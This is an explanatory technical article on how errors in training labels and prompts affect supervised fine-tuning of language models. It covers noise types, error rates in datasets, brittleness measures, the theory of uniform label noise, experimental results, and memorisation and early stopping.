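# Supervised Fine-Tuning on Noisy Data: How Errors in Labels and Instructions Affect Language Models, and Which Remedies Work

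## Fine-tuning on examples, and the kinds of error the examples contain

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on prompts paired with target answers. Developers use it to make a general text predictor follow instructions, sort documents into categories, write database queries or solve maths problems in a set format. The model learns to reproduce the targets, some of which are wrong. A target may be wrong because an annotator misread the question, a web page contained garbled text, or another model generated an answer with made-up details.

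Researchers have studied training on mislabelled data since the 1980s, mostly for classifiers that choose from a short fixed list of labels. The subject is more complicated for language models because their targets can run to thousands of words, a right answer can follow nonsensical reasoning, and pretraining has often made the right answer fairly likely before fine-tuning starts.

### What fine-tuning does

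In pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, but it may well respond to a question with more questions, because text on the web often continues that way. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the prediction task but uses a much smaller collection of prompts, each paired with the answer the developers want.

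Instruction tuning is SFT on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that the model learns to follow new ones. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, credits early collections such as Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0 with showing that training on varied tasks carries over to tasks absent from the training data. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts instruction tuning first in the usual sequence, before reward models and reinforcement learning, so the later stages build on what the model learned from it.

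The standard objective is the cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each target token, added up over the answer. For one record,

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the target answer, $T$ the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the answer tokens before it. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are $\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model computes with them. Training lowers the average of $L$ over all the records. In *RobustFT*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024) write the same objective compactly as $-\log p(y \mid q)$, where $q$ is the prompt.

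The formula does not account for whether a target is correct. With natural logarithms, a target token at probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. One at probability 0.01 adds 4.6, and the gradient on that token's score is about ten times as large. A competent model tends to give wrong answers low probability, so many wrong targets produce large gradients. Correct answers that are new to the model do too, which is why discarding every high-loss record is a bad idea. The context $y_{<t}$ also consists of the target's own tokens, including any mistakes. If the third line of a worked solution is wrong, the model learns to write the fourth line as a continuation of the wrong third.

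The training loss is usually summed over answer tokens only, with the loss on prompt tokens set to zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to respond, and that a loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can encourage the model to memorise prompts. The model is therefore trained to reproduce a falsehood in an answer but not a typo in a prompt. This fits the usual finding that errors in answers do more harm than errors in prompts, which *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports for three model families.

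Many fine-tuning runs leave the model's original weights unchanged. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains a low-rank matrix that is added to them. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$, the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. The number of trainable parameters is the rank times the sum of the layer's inputs and outputs (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). A layer with 4,096 of each has 16.8 million weights; at rank 8 its LoRA matrices have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* cites a 2025 result from Thinking Machines Lab that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with about 67% of the compute.

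### One record, damaged five ways

A training record might have the instruction "Solve the problem and show your working." The input is "Mara buys 4 pens at 3 euros each and a bag for 2 euros. What does she pay?" The target answer is "4 × 3 = 12. 12 + 2 = 14. She pays 14 euros."

| Damage | The record afterwards | Kind of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The target ends "She pays 17 euros." | Label noise |
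| Typos in the prompt | "Mara buys 4 pesn at 3 euros eahc and a bag for 2 euros." | Input noise |
| Shuffled words | "Working problem your the show solve and." | Input noise |
| Right answer, faulty working | "4 + 3 = 7. 7 × 2 = 14. She pays 14 euros." | Label noise |
| One mistake across a topic | "4 × 3 = 12. She pays 12 euros." Every other shopping problem in the dataset also leaves out the extra charge. | Label noise |

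Label noise means errors in the target, which may be a class label or a written answer. Input noise means errors in a prompt that is paired with a correct target.

The record with the faulty working would pass any filter that checks only the final number, and real records with faulty working pass such filters too. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audits medical reasoning traces, the step-by-step working before a final answer, from a model trained to imitate another model's working. A trace can rule out a disease for a false reason and still reach the correct option, because a later step makes up for the error or because the false claim was about an option that was wrong anyway.

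The shopping problems are the most difficult case because each target looks like an ordinary mistake. Only someone who reads a few dozen together will notice that they all err in the same direction.

### Random errors, hard cases and repeated mistakes

The noise rate, η, is the share of training examples that are corrupted. A model can learn very different things from two datasets with the same η, depending on where the errors are.

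Uniform noise corrupts every example with the same probability η and picks the wrong answer at random. With $K$ possible labels, each wrong label appears with probability $\eta/(K-1)$, and the correct label remains the most common one as long as η stays below $(K-1)/K$. For a four-way multiple-choice question, that limit is 75%. Because the errors favour no particular wrong answer, they largely cancel out, given enough data and a learner that doesn't fit each example individually. Experimenters like uniform noise because it is easy to produce and analyse. For free text they need a substitute, and *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* uses a typical one. It replaces the target with an answer to another question or, in a translation task, with an unrelated sentence. Such errors are far more obvious than most mistakes human annotators make.

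Label noise is instance-dependent when the probability of an error depends on the example, as when annotators make more mistakes on hard cases. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) writes this probability as $P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y)$, the chance of observing label $\tilde{y}$ given the input $x$ and the true label $y$. If it depends only on the true label, as when annotators confuse two similar categories equally often on every example, the noise is class-conditional. A common example of instance-dependent noise, used in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), is that doctors mislabel blurry X-rays more often than clear ones. That paper's theory for two-class problems requires the error rates for true positives and true negatives to add up to less than 1 at every input, not just on average. Suppose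 a yes-or-no dataset has a noise rate of 15% on the easy nine-tenths of its examples and 65% on the hard tenth. The overall rate is only 20%, but most labels on the hard tenth are wrong, and collecting more labels from the same annotators would reinforce the wrong answers.

A consistent error is the same kind of mistake made throughout a recognisable part of the data, so a model can learn it as a rule. This can happen even when the overall noise rate is low, since a topic may make up only 2% of a dataset and have a wrong answer in every example.

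Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, found real mistakes of this sort in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with queries in SQL, the standard database language. For a question about which film has the most ratings, the reference query sorts the films and keeps only the top row, which drops any film that ties for first place. Other queries count the same user several times because they lack the keyword DISTINCT. A model trained on the uncorrected records used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of the 30 test problems that called for it, as would be expected if it had learned the mistake as a rule. However, the model was trained by reinforcement learning, in which the faulty query determines the reward, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to SFT.

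### Where the errors come from, and how common they are

Even experts mislabel examples, and Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, list fatigue, inattention, thin guidelines and subjectivity among the causes. They had several language models relabel samples from four text datasets. Two experts then settled the cases where the models disagreed with the original label. Between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original labels were wrong. The true rates may be higher, because the experts did not check labels that the models agreed with. These datasets are used mainly for evaluation, but the same kinds of workers label training sets.

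Those workers vary widely in accuracy. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, compiled how often crowd workers matched an agreed correct label. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments, where 4,048 workers judged whether each comment was a personal attack, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 1.00. Tossing a coin would give about 0.5. A worker at 0.09 presumably mixed up the two answers, or labelled too few comments for the figure to be reliable.

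Scraping and automatic processing introduce further errors, including spelling mistakes, broken grammar and answers attached to the wrong question. Zhu and Choi had SQL experts check about 2,500 records drawn at random from BIRD's training set, with a second expert verifying each correction, and 61.1% of the records contained at least one error. The reference query was wrong in 52.1%, the question in 26.2%, and the accompanying background notes in 18.2%, so some records had more than one kind of error. An earlier partial audit of the same training set, which looked for only three types of error, reported a total error rate of 18.2%. Published error rates depend heavily on how thoroughly the data was checked, and most datasets have not been inspected this way.

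Models now write many of the answers used for fine-tuning. In s1K, a set of 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model, an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers correct, and 63.0% in a follow-up version. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, who built the set for *s1* (2025), kept the wrong answers on purpose because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. They had also removed most of the questions that either of two smaller models could solve, so the high error rate is unsurprising. Answers to easier questions can also contain many errors. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) describes training answers from an older Gemini model that were full of invented minimum scores and misattributed statistics. Of 40 sampled answers, 11 contained a clear factual error, or 16 on a looser count. These counts are at best a rough indication of the error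 rate, because the sample was small and a single model judged it.

Model-written errors also tend to recur, which makes them more like consistent error than uniform noise. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) tested this on marking names in text. A large model labelled the training data, a smaller model learned from those labels, and both then labelled the same test set. The large model had also made an error at the same spot for 79% of the names the smaller model missed, 81% of those it gave the wrong boundaries, and 55% of those it gave the wrong category. Some of that overlap must come from passages that are hard for any model, so the figures overstate how much the smaller model learned its errors from the large model's labels.

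All of these errors are accidental, unlike deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples chosen to change the model's behaviour.

### Measuring brittleness

Bad data could make a model brittle as well as less accurate. A brittle model's behaviour changes a lot after a small or irrelevant change in its input. Researchers measure brittleness in several ways, which don't always give the same result.

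The simplest test is to damage the prompts and measure how much accuracy falls. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), an off-the-shelf Qwen 7B model scored 72.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 66.3% once every instruction had been perturbed. Larger models also lose accuracy. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues added typos, split words and stray spaces to six multiple-choice benchmarks, after checking that the questions remained answerable. For two models from 2025, the worst of these word-level changes lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with its reasoning set to minimal.

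A second measurement leaves the prompts intact and rewords them. Choi defines sensitivity as the standard deviation of performance across a set of paraphrased instructions:

$$S(\theta) = \mathrm{Std}_{k}\; M(\theta, I_k)$$

where $I_k$ is the $k$-th wording and $M(\theta, I_k)$ the score of the model with weights $\theta$ under that wording. Scores of 70, 74 and 78 give a sensitivity of 4. A small $S$ can still hide a lot of movement, since a model may get different questions right under each wording and end up with the same total. Romanou and colleagues therefore track individual questions, and define brittleness as the share of the variance in right and wrong answers that comes from rewording or perturbing the same question. A model that always solves one half of the questions and never the other scores zero. One that solves every question under half of the wordings has the same average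 accuracy and the maximum score. Among the models they tested, the share reached about a half.

Fine-tuning on clean data also changes how much a model's accuracy varies between equivalent prompts, but researchers haven't established how. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that accuracy can differ by up to 76 points between equivalent prompt formats, and concludes that standard instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves this sensitivity largely intact. When Choi fine-tuned Qwen3 models on one narrow task, judging whether a passage answers a search query, sensitivity fell by 54–71% in the two smaller models and didn't clearly change in the 8-billion-parameter one. A model's sensitivity to prompts is therefore weak evidence of errors in its training data until someone runs the same test on a copy fine-tuned on clean data.

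The remaining measurement adds an irrelevant cue and records what changes. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) counts a statement as irrelevant if it is coherent but shares no entity, relation or topic with the question, such as "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently" placed before an unrelated question. *BanglaMATH* (2025) uses a harder test, adding details that fit the story of a school maths problem but don't affect its solution. Two such details cut the accuracy of both models tested by about 20%. In the pen problem, such a detail might be that Mara's brother owns six pencils. Researchers can run the same comparison on tasks that aren't scored for accuracy, for instance by checking whether a stray phrase in the prompt turns safe advice into harmful advice.

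## How wrong answers change what the model learns

A model fine-tuned with cross-entropy loss learns the proportions of right and wrong labels in its training data. Uniform noise makes the model less confident, but its first choice stays right until the noise rate is very high. Real fine-tuning often goes worse because developers train several times on few examples, and the errors in their data are systematic.

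### The lowest loss under uniform noise

Take one question with $K$ possible labels, and suppose it appears in the training data a very large number of times. Annotators sometimes err, so the copies don't all carry the same label. If a share $q_k$ of them carry label $k$, and the model gives that label probability $p_k$, the average loss on the question is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

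The first term, $H(q)$, is the entropy of the labels (a measure of how mixed they are) and doesn't depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the label shares, and is zero only when they are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the label shares, including the shares of wrong labels.

Under uniform noise, an ideal model therefore gives the right answer probability $1-\eta$ and each wrong one $\eta/(K-1)$. Its top choice is the most common label, so it stays right up to the limit given earlier:

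$$1-\eta > \frac{\eta}{K-1} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \eta < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

| Labels | Limit on η | Right / each wrong at η = 0.4 | Right / each wrong at η = 0.6 | Right / each wrong at η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 50% | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.70 |
| K = 3 | 66.7% | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.35 |
| K = 4 | 75% | 0.60 / 0.13 | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.23 |

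At a noise rate of 60%, a two-label model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, while a four-label model still gives the right answer twice the probability of any wrong one. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) points out that with 1,000 labels, the right answer remains the most likely at any noise rate below 99.9%. This tolerance holds only if the model always outputs its most likely answer. A chatbot that samples answers according to their probabilities would give wrong ones at the noise rate η, as its annotators did.

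Some questions are ambiguous even with perfect labels. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, cover these too. If $g$ is the vector of probabilities that clean labels would produce, noisy labels produce

$$\tilde g = \left(1 - \frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right) g + \frac{\eta}{K-1}$$

Below the limit, the factor in front of $g$ is positive, so every label keeps its rank. At η = 0.4, clean probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28, and the gap between the top two labels shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8. The ranking stays the same even if the noise rate varies between inputs, as long as the rate is below the limit for every input and annotators who err choose among the wrong labels uniformly at random.

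Confidence becomes unreliable at much lower noise levels than accuracy does. When a calibrated model gives an answer a probability of 60%, it is right 60% of the time. On unambiguous questions with 40% noise, the ideal model would report 60% and always be right. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, observed something close to this in Laya, a 395-million-parameter model that picks one option from a list, such as the department for a support ticket. After fine-tuning on 2,818 model-written examples with clean labels, its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 40% uniform noise, its average confidence was about 54%, roughly 24 points below its accuracy of 78.1%. Putting the clean model's confidence into the formula above gives 56–59%, depending on the number of options. The match is only suggestive, because the training software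 also adjusted the model's confidence on a held-back slice of the same noisy data.

### Where real data break the assumptions

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that neural networks can reach the best possible accuracy at any uniform noise rate below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. However, the proof requires the amount of data to grow without limit, and fine-tuning sets are often small.

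The two-label case shows why training on noisy labels takes more data. If each label is flipped with probability $\eta < 1/2$, a classifier with true error rate $r$ disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate $\eta + (1-2\eta)r$. This rate rises with $r$, so on average the more accurate classifier still disagrees less, and random flips preserve the ranking of classifiers, as in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026). But noise shrinks the differences between them. At $\eta = 0.4$, classifiers with true error rates of 10% and 20% disagree with the labels 42% and 44% of the time, and telling them apart takes many examples. The number needed grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. Compared with clean labels, that is about 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a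 lower bound of this form that holds even for learners running on quantum computers.

Khan and Misri's results fit the rule surprisingly well. With 20% uniform noise, their full set of 2,818 examples was worth about 39% as many clean examples, and half the set was worth about 34% as many. The two-label rule predicts 36%. Some of that agreement is probably luck, because most of their tasks have more than two options and they ran each noisy condition once. The noise lowered accuracy by 3.4 points with the full set and 5.6 points with the half set. At 10% noise, they detected no loss with the full set, although a loss of up to 1.7 points is within their margin of error.

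A network can tolerate very noisy labels if it has enough clean examples. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained an image network on handwritten digits with 100 random labels added for every correct one. The network still reached 91% accuracy, although about 89% of the labels were wrong. With ten classes, completely random labels would be wrong 90% of the time. To reach 90% accuracy, networks needed 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. These networks were trained from scratch, so the counts don't carry over to pretrained language models.

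Uneven errors lower the limit. Priebe and colleagues show that with ten classes, it falls from 90% to 50% if annotators confuse each class with only one neighbouring class, because only one wrong label can then outnumber the right one. They also restate a 1992 result for two labels with different error rates. If annotators mislabel 10% of one class and 30% of the other, a model trained without knowing those rates can make up to twice as many errors as the best possible classifier, and more data from the same annotators won't remove the excess.

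Errors that favor one wrong answer can do damage at rates well below 50%. When Khan and Misri made every wrong label the option that models trained on clean data most often confuse with the right one, 20% noise lowered the score by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from uniform noise at the same rate. One likely reason is that the model's first choice changes most easily on ambiguous cases. For example, clean labels might call a message a login problem 55% of the time and a password problem 45% of the time. If a fifth of the login labels turn into "password" and a fifth of the password labels turn into something else, the shares become 44% and 47%, and the model's first choice becomes "password". Uniform noise would have kept "login" ahead. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, since Khan and Misri used the test items themselves to work out which options were confusable.

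Rolnick and colleagues found less harm from errors that favoured one wrong label. Their digit classifier did about as well with these errors as with uniform noise until the favoured wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. Few handwritten digits are ambiguous, which may explain the difference.

The calculation also assumes that the model never sees the same labelled example twice. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes, or epochs, over one dataset, so the model sees the same wrong labels repeatedly and can lower its loss by memorising them. *Label Noise* (2023) gives a way to detect this. Under uniform noise, the lowest average loss a model can reach without overfitting is the entropy of the noisy labels. For unambiguous questions with 20% noise, this entropy is 0.50 with two labels and 0.72 with four. A training loss below that level means the model has begun to memorise individual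 errors.

### Flipped labels, typos and grammar errors compared

The April 2026 study *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tested how far language models fall short of this ideal. It fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B, all old or small by current standards, on three tasks: judging whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. The first two tasks had 10,000 training examples each, and translation had 20,000. Every test used 1,000 clean examples.

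The study corrupted 20, 30 or 40% of the training examples in one of three ways. For label noise, it swapped the sentiment labels "positive" and "negative", or replaced the answer or translation with an unrelated one. For typos, it damaged single characters in about 10% of the words in the prompt. For grammar errors, it changed about 15% of the words, turning "was" into "were" or "an" into "a". The scores below are accuracy for sentiment, F1 (word overlap with the right answer) for questions, and BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for translation.

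| Task and model | Clean | 20% wrong targets | 30% wrong targets | 40% wrong targets | 40% typos | 40% grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
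| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong targets lowered the score in 26 of 27 cases. Typos and grammar errors moved it by less than 3 points in all but one case. Typos raised the score in only 12 of 27 cases, which looks more like no effect than the mostly positive effect the study suggests. The comparison is also uneven, because a wrong target spoils the whole answer, while typos leave nine in ten words of the prompt intact. Heavier damage to the prompts might well do more harm.

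The most striking result is Qwen2's accuracy on sentiment, which dropped from 94.4% to 57.7% when 40% of the labels were flipped, even though the limit for two labels is 50%. It had scored 70.0% before any fine-tuning, so the noisy training made it worse. Too little data is unlikely to fully explain this, because by the two-label rule, 10,000 examples with 40% noise are worth about 400 clean ones, and 400 clean examples shouldn't make a model worse at judging reviews.

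The choice of examples to corrupt may be part of the answer. GPT-2's accuracy was 75.5% when the flipped labels were those with the most influence on the model, and 82.3% when they were chosen at random, so at least the 75.5% result overstates the harm of uniform noise. The method of fine-tuning seems to matter less, since GPT-2 did about equally badly with full fine-tuning and with LoRA.

### Irregular results and random seeds

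Several results in the table don't make sense as effects of noise. Llama-2 judged sentiment better with 30% of labels flipped than with none. On question answering, it scored 52.2 when 30% of the answers were wrong and 73.9 when 40% were. GPT-2 gained more than 8 points on question answering when 40% of its prompts contained typos, but lost slightly at 20% and 30%.

There is good reason to distrust such jumps, because accuracy at 40% flipped labels varied widely with the random seed, which set the starting values and the order of the examples. When the study repeated Llama-2's sentiment training at that noise level with three more seeds, the accuracies were 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The same seeds with clean labels gave between 94.0% and 94.5%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so at 27.2% the model had either learned the labels partly backwards or often failed to produce a valid label.

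These three runs differ by 68 points, more than any two noise levels in the table do. Most of the table's scores come from single runs, so we can't tell from it which model is most robust, or whether 40% noise is worse than 30% in a particular case. Wrong targets hurt performance across so many models and tasks that differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Measuring the harm in any one case, including Qwen2's collapse, requires repeated runs. Khan and Misri's four clean runs agreed to within 0.1 points, so a small spread between clean runs doesn't guarantee a small spread between noisy ones.

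### Changes inside the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each turning the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers called a representation. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compared the representations in models trained on clean data with those in models trained on noisy data.

The study used probes to find where a model encodes the sentiment of a review. A probe is a simple linear classifier that predicts the label from one layer's representation, and high accuracy means that the layer holds the sentiment information in an easily readable form. Questions and translation have no short list of labels, so for these the study used the logit lens. This method feeds a middle layer's representation into the model's output stage, skipping the remaining layers, and checks how highly the first word of the right answer ranks. The score is one divided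 by the rank, so fourth place gives 0.25. By both measures, early layers held little information about the task and later layers held more.

The study then measured how similar the representations were with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H, \tilde H) = \frac{\lVert \tilde H^{\top} H \rVert_F^2}{\lVert H^{\top} H \rVert_F \, \lVert \tilde H^{\top} \tilde H \rVert_F}$$

Each row of $H$ is the clean model's representation of one test item at a given layer, and each row of $\tilde H$ is the noisy model's. $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 when the two models arrange the test items in the same pattern, even if one pattern is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. Clean models trained with different seeds scored at least 0.890 against each other. Models trained on noisy data scored between 0.11 and 0.42 against clean ones,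 a far larger shift than a change of seed alone produces.

The early layers stayed similar in most cases, and the similarity fell in the later layers that held more information about the task. Qwen2's translation model was an exception. The study concludes that noise mainly affects task-specific layers. The differences do appear mainly there, but they may start earlier, because each layer works on the output of the one before and a small early change can grow in later layers. Swapping individual layers between a model trained on clean data and one trained on noisy data would better test where the differences start.

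Attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the other words in its context, changed little. The study compared the attention weights and the ranking of the most heavily weighted words. Wrong targets usually caused the largest changes, but even these were small. In GPT-2 and Qwen2 they were concentrated in the first layers, which is some evidence against the idea that noise mainly affects the later ones.

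Accuracy doesn't capture everything that noisy labels change in a model. The study split the test items by whether the noisy model still gave the same prediction as the clean one. For Qwen2 on sentiment with 40% flipped labels, final-layer CKA was 0.260 on items whose prediction had changed and 0.612 on the rest, so the representations moved even where the answer stayed the same. The calculation for uniform noise would suggest this, since noise narrows the right answer's lead long before it changes the first choice. The study didn't test whether a small change to the prompt would more easily change the predictions on the shifted items.

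### Errors in the source and in the translation

Translation allows a cleaner comparison of input and target errors, because an experimenter can damage either side of a sentence pair in the same way. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2-7B in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*. They replaced every sentence on one side of the training set with a machine translation of its counterpart. Some sentences were translated whole, with ordinary machine errors, and the rest were translated word by word. They trained on 32 or 1,024 English–German or English–Hausa pairs and tested the models on 11 translation directions.

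Errors in the target did much more harm than errors in the source, and word-by-word targets did the most. After training on word-by-word German, the model translated literally even in directions it hadn't trained on. Given a German sentence meaning "I find that really annoying", it wrote "The find I honestly said very annoying." It did the same with Chinese. Word-by-word translation is a fully consistent error, and the model applied the rule it had learned to other languages. Quality dropped visibly with as few as 32 examples.

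Bad Hausa targets did less damage than bad German ones. Llama-2's pretraining data contained very little Hausa, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't recognise the flaws well enough to imitate them. If they are right, models that are better at a language may learn to reproduce flaws in it faster.

Errors in the source sentences sometimes even helped. Models trained only to translate into English tended to answer in English when asked for another language, and noisy source sentences weakened that tendency. The noise helped by offsetting a separate flaw in the training set, so this result is a poor argument for adding noise to prompts in general.

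Later work mostly agrees. Zhu's 2025 thesis, *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, reports that 32 high-quality sentence pairs produced a better translator than 1,024 of medium quality. The April 2026 study also found that errors in targets did more harm than errors in sources in all three of its models. When 40% of the targets were replaced with unrelated sentences, GPT-2 lost 3.2 of its 5.1 BLEU points, Qwen2 lost 2.1 and Llama-2 lost 1.6, whereas typos in 40% of the sources lowered scores by at most 0.3. The two larger models' losses were modest because unrelated sentences contain no rule to learn.

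*Just Go Parallel* (2025), by contrast, trained models on a far larger collection of sentence pairs, tried filtering out the poor ones, and concluded that models at that scale are quite resilient to noisy data. Automatically collected pairs contain many different kinds of errors, which probably cancel out better than the errors in Zhu and colleagues' word-by-word translations.

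## When a model memorises wrong answers, and whether early stopping and small adapters prevent it

Once a model reproduces the share of each label in its training data, it can learn nothing more from random errors that would help on new questions. It can then lower its training loss only by memorising individual targets that the general pattern doesn't predict. Networks usually do this late in training, so stopping early can prevent a model from learning many of the random errors. Small adapters such as LoRA also often slow memorisation. Some researchers expect this because adapters have less room to store errors, but lack of room is a poor explanation in models with billions of parameters.

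### Why the shared pattern comes first

Take 10,000 restaurant reviews labelled positive or negative, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A training step adds up a push on the weights from every review. Under cross-entropy loss, the push is as strong as the gap between the label and the model's prediction. If the model gives the true label probability $p$, a correctly labelled review pushes $p$ up with strength $1-p$, and a mislabelled one pushes it down with strength $p$. Words like "terrible" appear in many reviews, so the pushes on them add up. The average net push is

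$$(1-\eta)(1-p) - \eta p = 1 - \eta - p$$

At the start $p$ is 0.5, so the net push is 0.1 per review, or 1,000 over the whole dataset. Each review also contains details that appear in no other review, such as a waiter's name, and each of these gets a total push of only 0.5. The model therefore learns the shared words long before the waiters' names.

When $p$ reaches 0.6, the pushes on the shared words cancel out, and the model's predicted probabilities match the label shares. Each mislabelled review still pushes on its own details with strength 0.6, and each correctly labelled one with strength 0.4. These pushes point in different directions, so they don't cancel out, and with further training the model memorises individual reviews.

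In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this for a linear classifier that separates two clusters of points, with nearly as many input dimensions as examples. The classifier first moves towards the correct boundary, then the correct examples lose their influence on the gradient, and eventually it memorises every wrong label. An image network trained with 40% of its labels flipped went through the same stages, predicting the true class of many mislabelled images before it switched to the wrong labels. To prevent the switch, Liu and colleagues added a term to the loss that keeps the model's predictions close to its earlier ones.

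This argument applies only to scattered errors. Examples with a consistent error produce gradients that share a direction, so a model can learn the error as early as any correct pattern.

### Phases in BERT, and later tests

In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) looked for these stages in BERT, a small 2018 language model, while fine-tuning it to mark names in news text. They randomly permuted up to half of the labels and saw three phases. In the fitting phase, scores on training and validation data rose quickly. In the settling phase, both scores stayed flat for several epochs, and BERT had not yet fitted the wrong labels. In the memorisation phase, it fitted them and its validation score fell. With 30% noise, the validation score during settling was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. More noise shortened the settling phase,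 and BERT without pretraining had no settling phase.

Later experiments mostly support the order. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong answers. By step 4,000 the models gave the right first digit for nearly all of the mislabelled sums, although the training data never gave that digit for those sums. They began to switch to the wrong answers after step 5,000. Even after the switch, the logit lens recovered the right digit from a middle layer about half the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. One layer later, the memorised digit had almost completely replaced the right one. The models were apparently still computing the right answer and then overwriting it, which may be why a few memorised errors did so little damage to their other sums.

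*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports when simple feed-forward networks start to memorise wrong labels. After five epochs, the networks predicted the true label for 96% of the mislabelled examples at 20% noise, and for 83% at 80% noise. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12.

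For language models that write out their reasoning, the nearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) reports that correct answers become more likely early in training, even on prompts with a wrong reference answer, because learning carries over from other prompts. The result may not transfer to SFT, which trains on every wrong target. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded only for answers it generates, so a wrong answer it never produces has no direct effect.

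A model can also fit wrong labels faster than right ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, and computed each update from the entire dataset. The networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster, as did a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. Liu and Lu attribute this to the larger gradient that each wrongly labelled example can produce. Fine-tuning normally uses small batches, so the effect may be rare in practice.

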